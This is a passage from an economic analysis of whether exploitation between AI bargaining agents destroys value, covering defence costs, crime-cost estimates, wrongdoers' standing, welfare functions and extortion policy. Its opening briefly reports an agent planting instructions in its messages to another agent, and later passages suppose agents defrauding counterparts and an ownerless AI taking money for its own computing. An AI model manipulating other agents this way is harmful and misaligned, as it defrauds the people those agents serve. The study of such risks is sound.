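Effort spent on taking value is itself a loss. A seller's agent might send a buyer's agent 500 sham enquiries to find the price at which it stops answering. The computing costs money and produces nothing that anyone wants. In a small documented case from Michelle Vaccaro's experiments, one agent planted instructions in its messages.

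Defending against exploitation also uses up value. A company might pay for another AI model to read every message before it reaches the purchasing agent, and have an employee approve every order over $1,000. Both cost money even if nobody attacks. Defence can easily be the larger loss. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, notes that Americans spent more on private security than governments spent on protecting them from crime. Shavell also compares an owner's motive for taking precautions with society's. The two may differ. Owners may buy too many visible alarms if these only send the burglar next door, which helps the owner but not society. They may buy too few hidden alarms if these make burglars wary of the whole street, because the neighbours benefit without paying. A message filter on a purchasing agent could have either effect.

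The best-documented digital case is spam, where defence and annoyance cost far more than spammers and their advertisers earn. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and that the figure would be much higher without the filters firms have paid for. Spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, or about one dollar of revenue for each $100 of cost. An earlier version of the paper found that the ratio of social loss to the spammer's profit was three times that of car theft. Spam is so wasteful because a message costs the sender almost nothing, while everyone who receives it loses a little, including the great majority who never buy. AI agents that can try the same trick on a million counterparts could cause losses in a similar pattern.

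Goods can also lose value when they move to someone who values them less. Suppose a fraudulent agent persuades the seller's agent to ship the machine against a forged payment, and the fraudster sells it for scrap at 15. The seller valued it at 40, so the fraud destroys 25 in addition to everything the fraudster spent. Posner mentions this loss in a footnote on theft, and in another he imagines a burglar who takes three radios and drops one on the way out. A high price alone doesn't destroy value this way, because money buys the same things in either party's account. But manipulation can cause a sale that should never have happened. If the seller's agent talks a buyer's agent into ordering a machine worth only 25 to the buyer, the sale destroys 15 at any price, since the machine cost the seller 40.

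The trade that people give up may be the largest loss of value, and it is the hardest to observe. Suppose an honest sale creates 100 in value, of which the buyer gets 50, while a dishonest seller defrauds him of 200. He will stop using his agent once more than one in five of the sellers it meets are dishonest. If one in four are dishonest, the average loss per missed meeting is 75, because three quarters of the meetings would have led to honest sales and the frauds would only have moved money.

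*Decomposing the Societal Opportunity Costs of Property Crime* (Compton, 2019) tries to measure this reaction with a model of the American economy. People who expect to lose part of their income to thieves work and invest less. That lowers output and wages, which makes theft more attractive relative to a job. In the model, property crime costs society up to 11 times the value of the goods that victims report stolen and lowers output by about 2.8% of GDP. Households' losses from theft account for 37% of the lost output. Earlier models left out these losses because the stolen goods in them were not taken from anyone. The results depend heavily on how the model represents people's choices. The factor of 11 also compares the loss with reported thefts only, and many victims never report a theft.

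### What crime takes and what it uses up

The economist David Anderson has made the broadest attempt to separate what criminals take from what crime uses up. In *The Aggregate Burden of Crime* (1999), he estimated the cost of all crime in the United States, and he has since revised the estimate twice. He counts every cost that would not exist if everybody obeyed the existing laws.

*The Cost of Crime* (Anderson, 2011) divides these costs into four groups. The first is production that only crime makes necessary, such as locks, police and prisons. The second is lost time, including time in prison and the time Americans spend locking and unlocking doors, which is worth an estimated $164 billion a year. The third is the monetary value of risks to life and health, and the fourth is transfers from victims to criminals. Because transfers are listed separately, readers who don't consider them losses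 can subtract them.

Anderson's 1999 study estimated that crime imposed a total burden of $1.7 trillion a year, including about $603 billion that criminals took from their victims, according to Security Sales & Integration's *A recent study estimates the aggregate burden of crime is $1.7 trillion* (2000). Crime therefore used up or destroyed about $1.80 for each dollar it transferred. The magazine noted that, by Anderson's reasoning, the entire $32.2 billion security industry was a waste of money.

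*The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (Anderson, 2021) raises the annual cost to $4.71–5.76 trillion with transfers and $2.86–3.92 trillion without them. Transfers make up the difference of about $1.85 trillion, so the loss is now $1.50 to $2.10 for each dollar transferred. A university press release on the 1999 study, Newswise's *New research shows that crime costs in U.S. have passed trillion-dollar mark*, gives the example of a $20,000 car, whose theft can cost society $40,000 to $100,000 once the police, the courts, missed work and new anti-theft devices are included. Subtracting the value of the car, which the thief now has, leaves a loss of $1 to $4 for each dollar stolen.

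These ratios are rough and do not measure the cost of one additional theft. Anderson's total includes murders and assaults that transfer nothing, as well as victims' fear and agony, which have no market price. *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of these crimes at $2.6 trillion, of which only $620 billion was monetary and the rest was lost quality of life. Crime is also a poor guide to hard bargaining, which involves no police or prisons. But if even half of Anderson's figure reflects spending caused by the prospect of transfers, it is a mistake to assume that involuntary transfers destroy no value.

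### How large the leaks must be

A sale of the machine creates a surplus of 100, so an exploitative sale is worth less than an impasse only if the leaks exceed 100. At a price of 135, the seller takes 45 too much, so the leaks would have to exceed about 2.2 for each excess unit she takes. Under Anderson's 2021 ratios, the leaks would total about 70 to 96, so the sale would still be better than an impasse, though only slightly at the upper end. At 150, she takes 60 too much and the break-even ratio falls to 1.7, which is within Anderson's range, so the sale could be better or worse than an impasse. Under the ratio for spam, either sale would be far worse.

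The break-even point is much lower if the parties have alternatives. If another buyer values the machine at 130, a failed sale is the better outcome when leaks exceed 10.

The comparison also depends on when we make it. Suppose each principal has already spent 25 on bargaining tactics. A sale now leaves them with a total of 50 and an impasse leaves them with −50. The sale is still 100 better, so the money already spent is no reason to walk away. At that point, only the agreement's own consequences can count against it, such as new defences, lost trust or more exploiters. A designer choosing an agent's policy in advance should also count the spending that the policy will encourage.

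Extortion creates no surplus to offset the leaks. In the false-complaints example, carrying out the threat would destroy 35, while paying the 20 leaves the total at 0 before any leaks. Every unit the extorter spends on finding victims, or the victim spends on protecting himself, brings their combined total below where it started. Paying can be better than refusing only because of the harm it prevents, and the extorter will not always carry out the threat.

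| Case | Total if the target agrees, before leaks | Total if the target refuses | Refusing is better if the leaks from agreeing exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 135, no other partner | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sale at 135, another buyer values the machine at 130 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Extortion, threat always carried out | 0 | −35 | 35 |
| Extortion, threat carried out one time in five | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| Extortion, threat is a bluff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

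More extorters make this worse. If ten of them compete to collect the 20, they spend 18 in total under the contest formula, and the victim's payment creates no value to offset this. Even this calculation understates the harm of extortion, because it assumes that the winner's gain of 20 fully cancels the victim's loss.

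## Whose gains and losses count, and how much

A payment of 20 to an extorter leaves total value unchanged only if we include her gain in the total and count each unit of it as much as a unit of the victim's money. The argument's third premise, that a unit of value counts the same whoever holds it, combines these two assumptions.

A person has standing in a welfare comparison if the comparison includes their gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae introduced the term in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (1986), by analogy with the legal right to bring a case. They complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting, and named foreigners, illegal aliens, fetuses and criminals as problem cases.

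Analysts who are vague about standing, meaning whose gains and losses count, can get the total wrong. In *Defining Regional “Standing” for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, Dobes describes a business case for a Canberra tram that counted extra income tax as a benefit to the local territory, although income tax goes to the national government.

Careful analysts also disagree about whether to count harm to people in other countries. Suppose an American factory's toxic emissions harm Canadians. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, treats standing as a question of rights, and by his rule an American study would ignore the harm because the Canadians cannot sue in an American court. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, wanted to count effects beyond national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that the list of costs and benefits would then never end.

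### Who counts in the machine sale

The machine costs the seller 40 and is worth 140 to the buyer. The table compares two exploitative sales with an impasse under different assumptions about whose gains and losses count.

| Whose gains count | Sale at 135 | Sale at 150 | Impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| The seller's | 95 | 110 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both, but nothing the seller gets beyond a fair 50 | 55 | 40 | 0 |

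The sale at 135 beats the impasse in every row, so we can prefer it without deciding whose gains and losses count. The sale at 150 has a higher total than the impasse but is worse for the buyer. If we give the seller's gain a weight w, where 0 ignores it and 1 counts it in full, the sale at 150 is worth −10 + 110w. It beats the impasse whenever w is above 1/11, so the seller's money can count for far less than the buyer's before the ranking changes.

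The last row is a middle position. Someone who objects to the overcharge can ignore the part of the seller's gain that comes from it and count the rest. Even the sale at 150 is then better than an impasse, because the machine still goes to the person who values it more.

Third parties can matter more than either bargainer. If the machine's noise costs the neighbours 30, a sale is worth 70 in total, and if the noise costs them 120, a sale is worse than an impasse. The price doesn't affect the neighbours, though, so their losses count against selling the machine at all and have little to do with exploitation.

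### Does a wrongdoer's gain count?

Economists have argued this point mostly about thieves. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, defined the net damage from a number of offences O as

D(O) = H(O) − G(O),

where H is the harm to victims and G is the gain to offenders. He saw crime as one of many activities that harm other people, like pollution. A regulator deciding how much smoke to allow will consider what the factory earns as well as what the neighbours suffer, and Becker treated offenders in the same way.

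Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, also counts criminals' gains like anyone else's, and one of his examples shows that this can determine whether a crime is worth preventing. A thief steals a television that is worth $500 to its owner and $400 to him. Preventing the theft would cost another $200 for police, courts and prisons. If the thief's gain counts, the theft costs society $100 and is not worth preventing. If it doesn't count, the theft costs $500 and is worth preventing.

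Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asked what evidence there was that society sets any value on the pleasure someone gets from murder, rape or arson. He thought society had "branded the utility derived from such activities as illicit". He allowed that an offence may occasionally do some good, as when an arsonist warms the neighbouring houses, but thought such gains too rare and too small to matter. Becker's model used offenders' gains to explain why the law does not punish every crime as harshly as possible. Stigler could explain this without counting those gains, because a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 has no reason not to take $5,000 instead.

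Lewin and Trumbull (1990), in *The social value of crime?*, went further, arguing that criminal law does more than put a price on harm, and that to call an act criminal is already to judge that it has no social value. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders’ Gains Be Counted?*, quotes them at length but defends Becker.

One reply to Stigler is that excluding wrongdoers' gains makes the analysis circular. Miceli quotes a later work in which Friedman mocks the procedure: "Benefits to bad people don't count, so rules against bad people are automatically efficient." Economics cannot help us decide which acts to forbid if we begin by ignoring everyone who would benefit from them. Miceli adds that who counts as the "offender" and who as the "victim" depends on who already has the legal right. When cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, the law could protect the farmer from the cattle or the rancher from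 the farmer's complaints. People who break an unjust law on principle are also offenders, and a rule that ignores offenders' gains would ignore theirs because a majority had voted against them.

This reply works well against using a legal label to settle what the law should be, but less well where we have other reasons to think an act is wrong. Counting the thief's $400 is also an ethical choice, as Lewin and Trumbull point out. Counting it in full oddly implies that someone who wants the television badly enough would do good by taking it, whatever the owner thinks. Friedman answers that a thief who values the television more than its owner does can usually buy it, so by stealing he gains only the price he avoids paying, which is exactly what the owner loses. The cost of the break-in then makes the theft wasteful. The exceptions are people who cannot make an offer, such as a starving hunter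 who breaks into a locked cabin to telephone for help, and most people would be glad to count his gain.

Perhaps both sides are wrong to look for a rule about whole persons. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, separate the question of who has standing from that of which of their preferences do. Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, had addressed the second question in his essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* by proposing to exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

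Harsanyi's rule doesn't exclude an ordinary wish for money, so most of what an exploiter gains would still count. If an extorter enjoys frightening her victim and spends the 20 she takes from him on groceries, we would ignore the enjoyment but count the benefit she gets from the groceries. Harsanyi wanted a broader theory that would separate legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but he knew of no clear criterion. He also noted that the philosopher Smart would not exclude even malicious preferences.

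According to Miceli, most economists regard the dispute as a matter of degree, because excluding offenders' gains only means that society should deter the same crimes harder. With AI agents, excluding those gains can reverse which of two outcomes ranks higher. The extorter, for example, demands 20 and threatens to file false complaints, which would lose the victim 30 and herself 5. If the victim refuses, she carries out the threat with probability q. When her gains and losses count in full, paying produces no net loss and refusing produces an average loss of 35q, so paying is better whenever q is above zero. When they don't count at all, paying produces a loss of 20 and refusing an average loss of 30q, so refusing is better if q is below two thirds.

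An offender's gains can also count in part. *Crime and Punishment* (McDonald, 1987) extended Becker's model so that victims, offenders and other citizens can have different weights. If the extorter counts half as much as her victim, refusing is better when q is below about 31%. The extorter's weight also affects how many extra threats a policy of paying can attract before it does more harm than good.

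The case for giving the gain a low weight is much stronger for extortion than for hard bargaining. A seller who asks for 135 and gets it has broken no rule, and Friedman's charge of circularity would be fair if we called her a wrongdoer merely for getting a good price. Extortion is different because everything the extorter gains comes from her threat, and we can see that without consulting the law. Fraud is closer to extortion, since a seller who gets 150 by tampering with the buyer's agent has done something she would hide from the buyer. If the agent offered 150 through its own mistake, the seller may have done nothing worse than accept.

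### What an agent owes its principal

Suppose the buyer's agent knows that nobody else wants the machine and that the seller will not go below 150. If the agent adds up both sides' gains, it should buy, because the total is 100 if it buys and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer would be right to complain, because he sent the agent to get him a machine worth having at the price, and it left him 10 worse off for a gain that goes entirely to the seller. He may choose to be generous and tell his agent to be, but without that instruction the agent is giving away his money without his permission.

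But a principal can't authorise what he has no right to do himself, so his agent may not forge documents or make extortionate threats for him. The agent has a duty to favour its principal only within those limits. It may keep the figure 140 to itself and refuse a bad price, even though the seller would gain more than the buyer would lose.

Harsanyi's discussion of promises suggests a good answer to a utilitarian who objects that partiality wastes value whenever the total would be higher without it. If people broke promises whenever doing so brought slightly more total benefit, nobody could rely on a promise, and people would stop doing useful things that depend on one. He therefore judges a moral rule by what would happen if everyone knew that people followed it. The same test applies to agents. If buyers knew that their agents would side with the seller whenever the seller stood to gain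 more, they would stop telling their agents what a machine was worth to them, and many would stop using agents. Sellers would learn to exaggerate how much they needed the money, which makes an agent that gives equal weight to its counterpart easy to exploit.

A developer or regulator is in a different position because it chooses rules for many agents and does not represent the buyer. The textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* makes a similar distinction between a financial appraisal from an investor's perspective and a social one. According to Dobes, a standard textbook recommends a national perspective for public projects but allows a second analysis for a client with narrower interests. He adds that most Australian consultants use only the perspective their client prefers.

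Suppose one developer supplies every agent in a market, and each customer buys as often as she sells. If all sales close at 135, she gains 5 as a buyer and 95 as a seller, an average of 50. A price of 90 would give her the same average. If buyers' agents insist on 90 and half the sales fail as a result, her average drops to 25. Hard bargaining over the price therefore mostly moves money between the developer's own customers, while every failed sale leaves them worse off overall.

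But this depends on customers taking turns with the stronger agent. If some always have the weaker one, later gains never make up for their losses, and the average doesn't show this. In Project Deal, the stronger model got $27 more for the same folding bike, and such gaps would add up for a person who had to use the weaker model in every trade. A developer may also have a commercial reason to ignore people who use a rival's agents, but a regulator does not. That makes the regulator the more natural judge of how much waste the market should accept to limit exploitation. The agent can then work for its principal within the rules, much as a lawyer does for a client.

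### Gains that reach no human

So far every gain has gone to a person, perhaps through an AI agent or a company. Now suppose that an AI system with no owner spends 40 on parts and labour, sells the machine to the buyer for 150, and spends the remaining 110 on computing for itself. If only humans have standing, the total is −10, because the buyer's loss is the only change in human welfare. The sale would then be worse than an impasse. At a price of 135, it would still be better than an impasse, since the buyer would gain 5.

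The system uses up the value by spending the money. If it left the 110 in an account forever, the computing it could have bought would be available to others, who would benefit from very slightly lower prices. Unspent money is closer to a transfer to everyone else who holds money than to deadweight loss.

The system's own gain would count only if its existence could go better or worse for the system itself, as it can for an animal but not for a thermostat. The money would also have to improve that existence, which a larger balance or a higher training score doesn't necessarily do. We would then need some way to compare that benefit with the buyer's loss. Whittington and MacRae list nonhuman entities among the cases that raise problems of standing. They describe counting a being's preferences if it has meaningful ones, counting its welfare if it can't express them, or letting others represent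 it.

An AI agent's statement that it wants the money is weak evidence of a meaningful preference, because the agent learned to write from people who want money and its instructions may tell it to ask for more. If we thought the system had a one in 20 chance of benefiting from money as much as a person does, and otherwise didn't benefit at all, its gains would have an expected weight of 0.05, which is less than the 1/11 needed to justify a sale at 150. A higher estimate could justify the sale, but it would also give exploiters a reason to create AI systems and claim that the systems benefit from the exploitation.

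### Three ways to score a bargain

After deciding who counts, we still have to combine their gains. The three principles that conflicted in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game are the usual ways to do this. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two principals' expected gains.

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum, V₁ + V₂.
- Egalitarian welfare is the smaller of V₁ and V₂.
- Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product, V₁ × V₂.

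All three are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the two parties swap places. Even this modest requirement rules out some outcomes. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players can settle on payoffs of 15 and 10 or of 1 and 11. The second player prefers the latter, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff.

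The three functions treat the machine sale quite differently if we use money as the measure of each party's gain.

| Outcome | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 90 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Sale at 110 | 100 | 30 | 2,100 |
| Sale at 135 | 100 | 5 | 475 |
| Sale at 150 | 100 | −10 | does not apply |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight | −40 | −20 | does not apply |

Nash welfare applies only when neither party ends up below the disagreement point. Otherwise the fight would score (−20) × (−20) = 400, far above an impasse and nearly as high as the sale at 135. When it does apply, we can use it without knowing how one party's units compare with the other's. If we measure one party's gains in cents instead of dollars, every product becomes 100 times as large and the ranking stays the same.

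All three functions rank the sale at 135 above an impasse. The choice between them can still matter for mild exploitation, because agents rarely choose between certain exploitation and certain impasse. Suppose again that the buyer's agent can accept 135 or insist on 90, and that if it insists, the seller gives in with probability s and otherwise walks away. Insisting brings each side an average gain of 50s.

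An agent that maximises utilitarian welfare should still accept if there is any risk of losing the sale. Egalitarian welfare is 5 if the agent accepts and 50s if it insists, so it should insist when s is above 10%. Nash welfare is 475 if the agent accepts and (50s)² if it insists, so it should insist when s is above about 44%. An agent that maximises egalitarian or Nash welfare will therefore accept a substantial risk of impasse to avoid a lopsided deal. Anyone who cares how the surplus is divided can agree that exploitation is better than impasse and still want agents that sometimes risk an impasse. Designers of AI benchmarks also choose a welfare function when they decide how to score a bargain.

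### What a unit of money is worth

Utilitarians want to add up utility, meaning how well off people are. Friedman instead measures a benefit by the most a person would pay for it, which depends partly on how much money the person has. Most economists assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra unit of money adds less utility the more money someone already has.

A common way to model the diminishing value of extra wealth is logarithmic utility, where a person with wealth x has utility ln x. An extra unit then adds about 1/x to their utility, so it matters about 100 times as much to someone who has 1,000 as to someone who has 100,000.

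Suppose an exploiter who has 100,000 takes 500 from a person who has 1,000. The victim's utility changes by ln(500/1,000) = −0.693, and the exploiter's rises by ln(100,500/100,000) = 0.005. The total amount of money is unchanged, but total utility falls by 0.688, which is 99% of the loss that destroying the 500 would have caused. The table compares other cases.

| Wealth of the person who loses 500 | Wealth of the person who gains 500 | Change in total utility | Compared with destroying the 500 |
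|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | −0.688 | 99% as bad |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.288 | 42% as bad |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | −0.000025 | 0.5% as bad |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | +0.400 | total utility rises |

Premise 3 is therefore nearly right when the sum is small compared with what both people have and they are about equally rich. It is far off when a poor person loses a large part of what they own. Similarly, Stigler concluded that stealing $1,000 is more than twice as harmful as stealing $500. If the victim has $2,000 and logarithmic utility, it is 2.4 times as harmful. By this measure, an exploiter who takes $5 from each of 100 people does less harm than one who takes $500 from one of them, unless the 100 people then spend more on defending themselves.

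In the machine sale, whether a difference in wealth can reverse the ranking depends on the price. At 150, the sale is better than an impasse if the seller's money has more than 1/11 of the weight of the buyer's. With logarithmic utility, this holds as long as the seller is less than about 11 times as rich as the buyer. If the buyer has 1,000 and the seller has 100,000, an impasse is better. At 135, both gain, so the sale is better however much their wealth differs.

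The logarithm is an assumption, and people can test it against their own attitude to risk. Someone with 1,000 and logarithmic utility would accept an even chance of losing 500 only if the other outcome were a gain of at least 1,000. Anyone who would accept a smaller gain has a utility curve that bends less. If utility rises with the square root of wealth, a gain of about 672 is enough. Taking 500 from the person with 1,000 and giving it to the one with 100,000 would then be 91% as bad as destroying it, so that result does not depend much on the exact curve.

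Harsanyi also used people's choices under risk to measure how much things matter to them. We can infer from these choices how one person values different amounts, but we need a further assumption to say that two people with the same wealth get the same utility from it. Harsanyi warned that we may have too little information for such comparisons between people.

The same arithmetic makes some exploitation look beneficial. When the person with 1,000 takes 500 from the person with 100,000, the taker's utility rises by 0.405 and the victim's falls by only 0.005. Total utility would stay the same even if the taker kept only about 5 of the 500. Becker recalled in a lecture that early in his work on crime he could not see why theft was harmful, since it seemed only to move resources, usually from wealthier people to poorer ones. His answer, like Tullock's, was that theft is harmful because of the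 spending it causes.

Whether this spending cancels the gain depends on who bears it. At Anderson's lower 2021 ratio of $1.50 lost for each dollar transferred, a transfer of 500 would mean losses of 750. If these losses fall in small amounts on people who have 100,000 each, they reduce total utility by about 0.0075, so the theft still does more good than harm by this measure. If they fall on people who have 1,000 each, they reduce it by 0.75, nearly twice what the transfer added. The second case is at least plausible, because poor people often live near the thieves and pay for the locks.

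Exploiting the rich is a poor way to help the people who need money most, even when it would raise total utility, because the gains go to whoever is best at exploiting. *Optimal Deterrence, Inequality and the Jean-Valjean Effect* finds in a theoretical model that harsher deterrence can increase crime among desperate people. In that model, the policy with the lowest net social cost combines deterrence with transfers that reduce inequality.

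An analyst can account for these differences in a welfare comparison by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which under logarithmic utility is inversely proportional to their wealth. A bargaining agent would find this hard because it seldom knows what its counterpart's principal owns, and if agents gave better terms to the poor, every counterpart would claim that its principal was poor. A regulator can use weights more safely because it only needs to know which groups tend to lose. If the strongest agents are expensive, the losers will mostly be people with less money, and the regulator should treat exploitation as considerably worse than a simple transfer.

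## Why paying exploiters can produce more of them

The argument's fourth premise is that we can judge each case alone. Extortion challenges this premise most, because an extorter has nothing to sell and will only threaten someone who might pay.

Suppose an extorter's agent threatens to take down a company's online shop unless the company pays 30. The attack would cost the company 100. The extorter spends 2 to prepare and send each threat, and another 5 to carry out an attack.

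| What happens | Company | Extorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays | −30 | 28 | −2 |
| The company refuses and she attacks | −100 | −7 | −107 |
| The company refuses and she gives up | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the threat has arrived, and if the extorter really would attack, paying saves the company 70 and improves the total by 105. Before any threat arrives, the company is choosing a policy, which may affect how many threats it gets. The attempt ratio measures this effect by dividing the number of threats the company would get if its policy were to pay by the number it would get if its policy were to refuse.

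### How many extra threats it takes

If a company known for refusing gets 10 threats a year and the extorters carry out all of them, the total loss is 1,070, or 107 per threat. A paid threat lowers total welfare by only 2, so a policy of paying would have to draw 535 threats a year to do as much damage. Refusing is therefore better for total welfare only if paying draws more than 53.5 times as many threats (107/2). The company itself loses 100 per threat when it refuses and 30 when it pays, so refusing is better for the company once paying draws more than about 3.3 times as many threats.

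Those two numbers are far apart. With an attempt ratio of 10, the company loses 3,000 a year by paying and 1,000 by refusing, so it should refuse. But a regulator who counts everyone's money equally would want it to pay. The extorters keep 2,800 of the 3,000, so the total loss is 200 if the company pays and 1,070 if it refuses.

The gap comes almost entirely from how we count the payment. If the extorter's gains and losses have a weight w, a paid threat costs 30 − 28w and a refused one costs 100 + 7w, so the ratio at which refusing becomes better is

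(100 + 7w)/(30 − 28w).

The required ratio is 3.3 when w is 0, 6.5 when w is 0.5, 22 when w is 0.9 and 53.5 when w is 1. As w rises from 0 to 1, the loss from a refused threat rises by 7%, while the loss from a paid one falls by 93%. At full weight the 30 cancels out, and only the 2 spent on making the threat counts against paying, so the ratio is very sensitive to that amount. If AI agents reduce it from 2 to 1, the required ratio doubles to 106. Paying then looks more acceptable, even though threats will probably also become more common.

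Defence spending brings the two answers closer together. If companies that pay spend 10 on protection for each threat they expect, a paid threat lowers the total by 12, and the required ratio drops from 53.5 to 8.9. Extorters' own spending can have a larger effect. Tullock's argument about thieves suggests that extorters will compete for paying victims until they have used up the 28 that each payment leaves them. A paid threat then costs 30 in total, and refusing is better above a ratio of about 3.6, close to the company's own threshold. Whether an extorter's gain counts matters much less if she has to waste most of it to get it. (Refusing may require spending too. If it takes 10 of backup systems per threat, and paying has none of these side costs, the required ratio rises to 58.5.)

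The case for refusing is stronger if the extorter sometimes bluffs. If she attacks with probability q after a refusal, the required ratio falls to 1 + 52.5q for total welfare and 3.3q for the company. When she attacks one time in five, these are 11.5 and 0.67. The company's ratio is below 1 whenever q is below 30%, which means it should refuse even if paying would attract no extra threats. Attacking a company that has refused gains the extorter nothing from that company, so her only reason to spend the 5 is to frighten others. That reason disappears if nobody is going to pay anyway, so the expected loss from refusing falls as more companies refuse. This may not work on an AI agent designed to attack after every refusal.

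An extorter who always attacks after a refusal profits if the probability p that a victim pays is above 20%, since 30p − 5(1 − p) then exceeds 2. One who only bluffs needs about 7%. The ratio depends on whether extorters can tell payers from refusers. Those who can will threaten only the payers, so the ratio has no upper limit, while those who can't will threaten both equally, which makes the ratio 1. Real cases presumably lie in between, and Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate an effect that would put the ratio below 2.

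### Hawks, doves and retaliators

Evolutionary game theory can show how a population of exploiters grows and the size at which it stops growing. Strategies that earn more become more common because animals that use them breed more and designers of AI agents copy whatever works.

*Evolutionary Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Jones (2008), describes the hawk-dove game, in which pairs of players meet over a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the cost of a fight is 100. Two doves share the prize and get 10 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the dove backs down, so the hawk gets 20 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight with equal chances of winning, and each gets an average of (20 − 100)/2 = −40.

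The first hawk in a population of doves earns 20 per meeting while the doves earn 10, so others copy it. As hawks spread, they meet each other more often. If a fraction x of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 20 − 60x on average and a dove earns 10 − 10x. These are equal when x is 20%, and everyone then earns 8 instead of the original 10. This share of hawks depends only on the ratio of prize to cost, so Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the same 20% for a prize of 2 and a cost of 10.

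| Who meets | Share of meetings | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doves | 64% | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| A hawk and a dove | 32% | 20 and 0 | 20 |
| Two hawks | 4% | −40 and −40 | −80 |

When a hawk takes the prize from a dove, the total is still 20, so exploitation by itself destroys no value here. All of the loss comes from the 4% of meetings in which hawks fight each other. In any single meeting, a dove is right to concede to a hawk, because fighting would leave it worse off. But these concessions make it profitable to be a hawk, and so they lead to the fights between hawks.

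Fighting does less damage overall when each fight is more destructive, because fewer agents become hawks. If a fight destroys 40 units of value, half the population become hawks and the average payoff falls to 5. If it destroys 1,000, only 2% become hawks and the average payoff is 9.8. This assumes that hawks have had time to learn how destructive fights are. If the first few fights were between very powerful systems, they could do great damage before hawks learned this.

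Two contestants can together lose as much as the prize is worth, even if neither gets hurt. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, studied displays, in which the animal that holds out longer wins and both lose more the longer the display lasts. He looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare newcomers with a different strategy cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. The stable strategy is to choose at random how long to hold out, with the average loss from waiting the full chosen time equal to the value of the prize. The display ends as soon as one animal gives up, so for a prize worth 20, each animal loses 10 on average and the two together lose 20. Two AI agents that each wait for the other to concede could end up in the same position if delay harms both of their principals.

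A retaliator behaves like a dove until its counterpart attacks, and then fights back. In a population of retaliators, each earns 10, while a lone hawk would earn −40. Retaliators also protect doves if there are enough of them. When a fraction r of the others are retaliators and the rest are doves, a first hawk earns 20 − 60r. Once r exceeds one in six, that is less than the 10 the others earn from each other, so the hawk cannot spread. In 1973, Maynard Smith and George Price concluded that answering escalation with escalation was the stable way for animals to fight, and that this could explain why they so rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other.

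But retaliators have trouble getting established. A single retaliator that joins the settled population of 20% hawks and 80% doves earns 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 10 = 0, while everyone else earns 8. The outcome for a population therefore depends on its starting mix. One of Jones's simulations ended with two thirds doves and one third hawks. Another, which started from a different mix, ended with 69% retaliators, 31% doves and no hawks.

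Even where retaliators succeed, they never earn more than the doves. As long as there are any hawks, retaliators earn less, because they fight the hawks while the doves step aside. Once the hawks are gone, the two earn the same, so the doves can slowly replace the retaliators until hawks can return. Deterrence is a public good in this game because the doves benefit from it without having to fight.

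### Extortionate strategies in repeated games

Agents in the hawk-dove model do not remember whom they have met. But when the same two agents deal with each other repeatedly, an exploiter can make its cooperation depend on the victim's.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in every round whether to help each other. Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other player 3. If both always help, each earns 2 a round, and if neither does, each earns 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With an extortionate strategy, the player makes sure that

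own payoff − P = χ × (counterpart's payoff − P),

where P is what each gets when neither helps and χ is a number above 1.

The general proof takes some algebra, but the case where χ = 3 and P = 0 is simple. The extortionate player helps 60% of the time if the counterpart helped in the previous round, and never if it did not. Each time the counterpart helps, it spends 1 and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, a net gain of 0.8. The extortionate player receives 3 and spends 0.6 on average, a net gain of 2.4. This is true of every act of help, so no strategy lets the counterpart change the three-to-one ratio. It can only change how much the two of them earn, and it earns the most by helping every time.

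Despite the name, this is closer to hard bargaining than to extortion as defined for threats. The counterpart ends up with 0.8 a round, more than it would have had without any cooperation. But the strategy also destroys some value, because the extortionate player withholds help 40% of the time. The two earn 3.2 a round between them, a fifth less than the 4 they would earn by always helping. The counterpart can fight back by refusing to help, but then it loses 0.8 a round and the extortionate player loses 2.4. Refusing only makes sense if the extortionate player will eventually change its behaviour.

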